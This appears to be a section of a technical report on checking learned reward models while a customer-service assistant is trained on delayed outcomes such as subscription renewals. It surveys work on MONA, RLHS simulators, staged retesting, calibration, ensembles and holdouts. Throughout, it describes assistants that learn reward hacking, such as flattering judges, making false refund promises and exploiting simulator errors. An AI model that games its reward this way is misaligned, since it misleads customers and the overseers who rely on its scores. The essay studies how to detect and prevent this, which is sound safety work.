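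Shopping is also unusually easy to simulate, because whether a purchase was suitable depends only on a list of product features. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants in each. The simulated customer chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But the result for shop choice is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and a majority's choice is easier to predict than one person's.

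Simulations of individuals have been less accurate. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a language model that played individual buyers predicted their responses with 61.6% accuracy on average, and did better than 50% for about four buyers in five. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated feedback on coding agents with real corrections by five AI researchers. The simulator identified the preference behind a correction in about 67% of cases. Predicting a customer's whole year would be harder than either task.

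Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive the simulator. But the chatbot can still exploit mistakes that the simulator always makes. For example, if the simulator leaves out the expiry of introductory prices, training will favour a chatbot that steers customers towards introductory offers.

Their theoretical guarantee has a related gap. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps of the future, the error in comparing two policies is at most

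$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With monthly rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, stopping the simulation after 12 months causes an error of at most 10.3, out of a possible total of 20. Stopping after five years causes an error of at most 0.9. These bounds don't cover the error from simulating the future inaccurately.

### Where they conflict and where they combine

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate single-step cheating from multi-step cheating. Farquhar and colleagues reply to RLHS that flattery is a single-step problem, which MONA doesn't address. They worry that using hindsight to fix flattery will bring back multi-step cheating, and they cite their experiment with the frozen loan model.

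RLHS's simulated customer is comparable to the frozen loan model, because each reads the agent's text and makes a decision whose result sets the reward. The results differed because the shop's reward measured whether customers got what they needed, while the loan reward measured agreement with biased decisions. The reliability of hindsight therefore depends on the outcome measure, and that of foresight on how well the judge resists persuasion. The subscription company has both problems, since its retention figure includes customers who couldn't find the cancel button, and its supervisors would be reading text written by a persuasive assistant.

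One way to combine the methods is to use outcomes that arrive soon and are easy to check, and foresight for the rest. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that allows this. The agent optimises real rewards over the next $M$ steps, and approval covers everything after that:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{t+M}\gamma^{j-t}\,r^I_j + r^A_{t+M+1}\right]$$

The company could count whether a promised refund arrived within a week and whether the customer had to write again about the same problem. The false refund promise would then lose reward, while the March message about payment emails would still get no credit for what happened in October. A longer window usually gives the policy more opportunity to cheat. In Camera Dropbox, a longer window was safe when the cheat took more steps, but a developer who doesn't know what the cheat is can't know how many steps it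 takes.

Developers can also use outcomes to train the forecaster instead of the assistant, as Turtel and colleagues do with news events. They contrast their method with using a judge that reassesses the same information the forecaster had, which can pass on the judge's biases. The company could show its supervisors how their past predictions turned out, then have them judge new replies before the outcomes are known. It should give them a record of what the assistant did, such as whether it issued the refund, rather than only the assistant's account of it.

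A well-trained forecaster would still correctly predict that customers who can't find the cancel button will stay. Its forecast should therefore inform the supervisor's approval without replacing it, and the supervisor should reject any step whose benefit to the customer is unclear. Neither MONA nor RLHS tested this arrangement. Supervisors could read only a small share of the conversations that training produces, so a learned model would have to judge the rest. Heath's short runs do not settle whether that would be safe.

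## How can the model be checked while the policy changes?

A reward model that passed its tests on last year's conversations may fail on conversations with an assistant that has since learned to behave differently. The subscription company can guard against this by training in short stages and retesting the reward model on the latest assistant's conversations before each new stage. Researchers have tried most parts of this procedure, but mainly on tasks whose outcomes are known immediately.

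### A staged procedure

1. Set pass marks before training. The company writes down how large a gap between predicted and realised renewal it will accept, how many outcomes it will collect and what it will do if the model fails. This makes a bad result harder to excuse later. A few marks work better than many, since a perfect model would fail at least one of 20 independent tests 64% of the time if each had a 5% false-alarm rate. No mark covers a behaviour that nobody thought of.
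2. Optimise until the KL divergence reaches a fixed limit, which should be low if outcomes are few, as the rule proposed by Aouad and colleagues implies. The limit contains damage but detects nothing, and a rare, hugely overrated reply can appear without exceeding it.
3. Stop, freeze the assistant and collect its conversations. The company can compare these with the old ones the same day. If replies have doubled in length, or the share scoring above 0.9 has jumped, it knows where to look, but not whether customers are better off.
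4. Get the outcomes. A coding agent's developer runs the tests, while the company gives the frozen assistant to a random group of customers and waits. Extra cases with high scores help to reveal what training is exploiting. Very rare behaviour can still escape. If none of 400 random conversations contains a false promise, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%.
5. Compare predictions with outcomes, checking both calibration and the ranking of replies to similar customers. This finds errors that are common in the sample, but not faults in the outcome measure, such as the hidden cancel button.
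6. Correct the model. A new calibration curve is enough if the predictions are off by a similar amount everywhere. If the errors belong to one kind of behaviour, such as false promises, the model needs retraining, because a curve can't separate them from honest replies with the same score. The company then needs fresh outcomes to test the corrected model.
7. Train the next stage and repeat. A pass applies only to the assistant that produced the conversations.

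### How many outcomes, and how long a wait?

If the predicted rate is 0.80, the standard error of the realised rate over $n$ customers is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/n}$, which is 0.04 for 100 customers and 0.02 for 400. A realised rate of 0.73 could therefore be due to chance with 100 customers, but with 400 it is 3.5 standard errors below the prediction.

Smaller gaps take more data to detect. If the true rate is 0.75, the company needs about 420 outcomes for an 80% chance of noticing the gap, assuming it accepts a 5% chance of failing a correct model. Checking five different levels of prediction equally well would take around 2,000 outcomes in total.

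The wait is harder to shorten. Suppose the company settles for measuring retention at six months and updates its assistant every week. It will make about 26 updates before the first customers reach six months, and about 30 before the whole test group does if recruiting takes four weeks. Pausing training for each check would limit the company to at most two stages of training a year, but if it keeps training, the results will be about an assistant it replaced half a year earlier.

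Weekly updates also invalidate the test unless the company keeps the test group on one fixed version of the assistant. Otherwise, a customer who joins in January talks to 26 versions by the end of June, and the outcome doesn't measure the value of any single version.

A company can end a bad stage sooner by watching early cancellations. If the model predicted that 16 of 400 customers would leave in the first month and 48 do, the company has no reason to wait for the remaining results. Few cancellations in the first month are much weaker evidence that the stage is going well.

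### Does repeating the cycle work?

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of sampling responses from the latest policy, labelling them, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. The policy was a small language model, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, labelling responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. Over-optimisation shrank over the rounds, but for most versions of the method the gains faded after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

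Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was also reliable, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that started from later versions often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

Pooling is harder for the subscription company because a renewal reflects how a particular assistant handled the rest of the year, whereas a preference between two replies means the same thing whichever assistant wrote them. The company could add the assistant's version to the model's input, but the newest version would then have the fewest examples.

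New outcomes matter more than retraining itself. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), updating a reward model on labels derived from its own scores improved only slightly on ordinary training. *LLM-Auction* (2025), a method for placing advertisements in a language model's answers, freezes the language model, deploys it to collect new feedback from users, retrains the reward model and only then updates the language model. The subscription company needs something close to this, but its outcomes arrive after a long delay.

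### Reweighting old trajectories

The company could try to avoid the wait by making its old records resemble the new assistant's. *Importance weighting*, which the sepsis researchers used to evaluate their policies, gives each old trajectory the weight

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

When a few trajectories dominate, as they did in the sepsis data, the *effective sample size* measures how many equally weighted ones would be about as informative:

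$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 trajectories have a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of about 0.53. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,260, so the sample gives an estimate about as precise as 190 equally weighted trajectories would. At a renewal rate of 0.80, the standard error rises from 0.013 to 0.029.

The problem is much worse for long trajectories because the ratios multiply, as in the 200-token reply earlier. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000. Weighting also can't be used to estimate what happens after a false promise if the old assistant never made one.

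Developers can also use the weights to retrain the reward model. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) did this between stages of training, using the original preference comparisons and no new labels. On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after three rounds of their method, as judged by another reward model.

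The weights may have contributed little to the gain. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 14,000 into 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of experiments, each run once, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. These results support training in stages more than they support reweighting as a substitute for new outcomes.

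### Calibration measured during training

When a program can check answers immediately, developers can measure calibration on every answer the policy writes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Their reward came from a much larger model of their own, which estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They calibrated this larger model on 1,024 answers by other language models and then froze it. They also checked each of the policy's answers against an answer key, but did not use the results in the reward.

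Over the 25,600 answers in the run, the reward's expected calibration error was 0.074. A judge built on the same model, but using its ordinary next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141 in its own run. The first reward averaged 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout its run, and there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it.

Training with the better-calibrated judge raised accuracy on held-out problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key reached 76.9%, and training on random rewards reached 72.8%. With the less calibrated judge, accuracy reached 75.5%. The difference between the two judges was not statistically significant, so halving the calibration error didn't clearly produce a better policy. Training compared answers to the same problem, so any error those answers shared had no effect.

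Calibration also failed when the mix of problems changed. In a second run, on problems that the starting policy mostly got wrong, the reward predicted that 28% of answers would be correct, but only 17% were. On programming tasks outside the training runs, the calibration error was 0.142, and refitting the curve on 100 labelled programming answers cut it to 0.090. The subscription company might see a similar failure after a billing fault, when most customers who write in are angry.

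The study tested one small policy for 100 steps, with one run per reward. Its main result applies poorly to delayed outcomes, because a mathematics answer is already right or wrong when the judge reads it, whereas a renewal also depends on what the assistant does next. Its method of checking applies better, since the company can log every prediction during training and keep the conversations. However, the company will learn the outcomes only for conversations with real customers, and only months later. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) updates a learned scorer at every training step to match the current policy's outputs, which is possible because human labels are already available to learn from.

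### False positives in a robot's reward model

Some growth in a reward model's errors may be harmless. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy in a simulator using only the labels from a reward model, which classified each attempt as a success or a failure from video. The simulator also provided the true outcomes, so they could track three measures on the policy's new behaviour. *Recall* is the share of real successes that the model labels as successes. The *false positive rate* is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. *Precision* is the share of attempts labelled as successes that really succeeded.

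In the longest training run, the true success rate rose from about 0.55 to 0.70 over the first 300 or so updates, even though the false positive rate climbed from about 0.08 to 0.3. The policy was failing less often, so there were fewer failures to mislabel. With a success rate of 0.70, a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.3, precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) is about 88%. After those updates, precision dropped, and the true success rate stopped improving and then fell.

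A second reward model had a lower false positive rate, between 0.1 and 0.2, but recognised only 70% to 80% of successes. The policy trained on it didn't improve at all. A third model, trained on the same number of trajectories as the second, recognised about 98% of successes, and its policy improved steadily throughout the 200-update run. Its training data included attempts by a more skilful policy, which may explain the difference.

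If the pass mark had been based only on false positives, the successful run would have been stopped too early, and the reward model from which the policy learned nothing would have passed. A single check would also have been inadequate in the study's longest run, where the reward model would have passed at update 200 but was doing harm by the end, at update 500.

The exact levels won't transfer, because they come from three runs on one set of simulated tasks. The subscription company could still use the same comparison if it treated predictions above a chosen threshold as claimed successes. But in the robot study, precision fell at about the same time as performance, so it gave little warning. The company's outcomes take six months to arrive, so it would see the fall about 26 updates late.

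### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers hope to detect errors before outcomes are known by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. But in two of the tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses, out of 16, more than half the time. Disagreement also grew as a policy was trained against one of the models.

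Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging five reward models reduced reward hacking, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Coste and colleagues had presented such ensembles as an effective remedy the same year, but Eisenstein and colleagues were more cautious because all the models shared some errors. For example, policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained to be helpful overused a stock answer format.

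A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), supports the caution. A policy trained on the combined judgement of several language models improved at first, but then its accuracy on school mathematics fell while its reward kept rising. The same had happened with a single judge.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates flattering replies by 0.2, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if flattery really were worth 0.2 more. Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond the scores, such as realised outcomes.

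Shared errors also limit what averaging achieves. If the errors of $J$ equally noisy judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In one audit by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.8.

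*Pessimistic* scoring uses disagreement to lower the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

The expectation is taken over the models' scores for one reply. A large $\beta$ gives their average and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the average minus a penalty for variance. If four models score a reply 0.9 and a fifth scores it 0.2, the average is 0.76, the minimum is 0.20 and the formula with $\beta = 0.2$ gives 0.50. If all five models wrongly score the reply 0.9, the average, the minimum and the formula all give 0.9.

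There is little evidence that pessimism beats averaging. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism can improve best-of-n selection, but only in a deliberately simplified mathematical model. When Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems, choosing by the average score picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty each gave 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. The model that wrote the answers was correct in only 3% of its attempts, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

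The subscription company can use disagreement between the models as an early warning and to choose which conversations to follow up. It should not treat agreement as a pass, because five models trained on the same customers can all give long chats higher scores even if long chats don't cause renewal.

### Holdouts and exploration

Calibration on the new assistant's customers shows whether the predictions are right, but not whether the new assistant is better than the old one. Suppose the model predicts that 75% of customers will stay if they use the old assistant and 80% if they use the new one, and 80% of the new assistant's customers do stay. If a competitor raised its prices in the meantime, 80% might also have stayed with the old assistant.

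A *randomised holdout* keeps a random group of customers on the old assistant over the same period. Comparing them with customers on the new one measures the total effect of the change, including effects that the reward model doesn't account for, but doesn't show which replies caused it. At a retention rate near 80%, the company would need about 6,300 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. The holdout must also last long enough, since some effects change sign only after months or years.

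The company can learn about particular actions by keeping some randomness in the assistant's choices, as the *Globe* team did in its second experiment. Suppose 10,000 customers report a double charge, and in 2% of these cases the assistant offers a call with a human instead of its usual refund. That gives 200 outcomes and a standard error of about 0.03 for the renewal rate after a call. If that rate is ten percentage points lower than after a refund, the company loses about 20 renewals by running the experiment. The company should record the probability of each choice so that it can weight the results correctly later.

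Pessimism discourages this kind of exploration. Reward models tend to give conflicting scores to unfamiliar actions, so a pessimistic reward steers the assistant away from them, and the company never gets the outcomes that would show which scores were accurate. The company can use pessimistic scores for most conversations and, in a small random share, try options that its staff have approved.

That share should not include false promises or hidden cancel buttons. The company will therefore still have little data on the outcomes of such actions, and the reward model may continue to overrate them. The company needs to forbid these actions with explicit rules and check for violations directly, whatever retention the model predicts.
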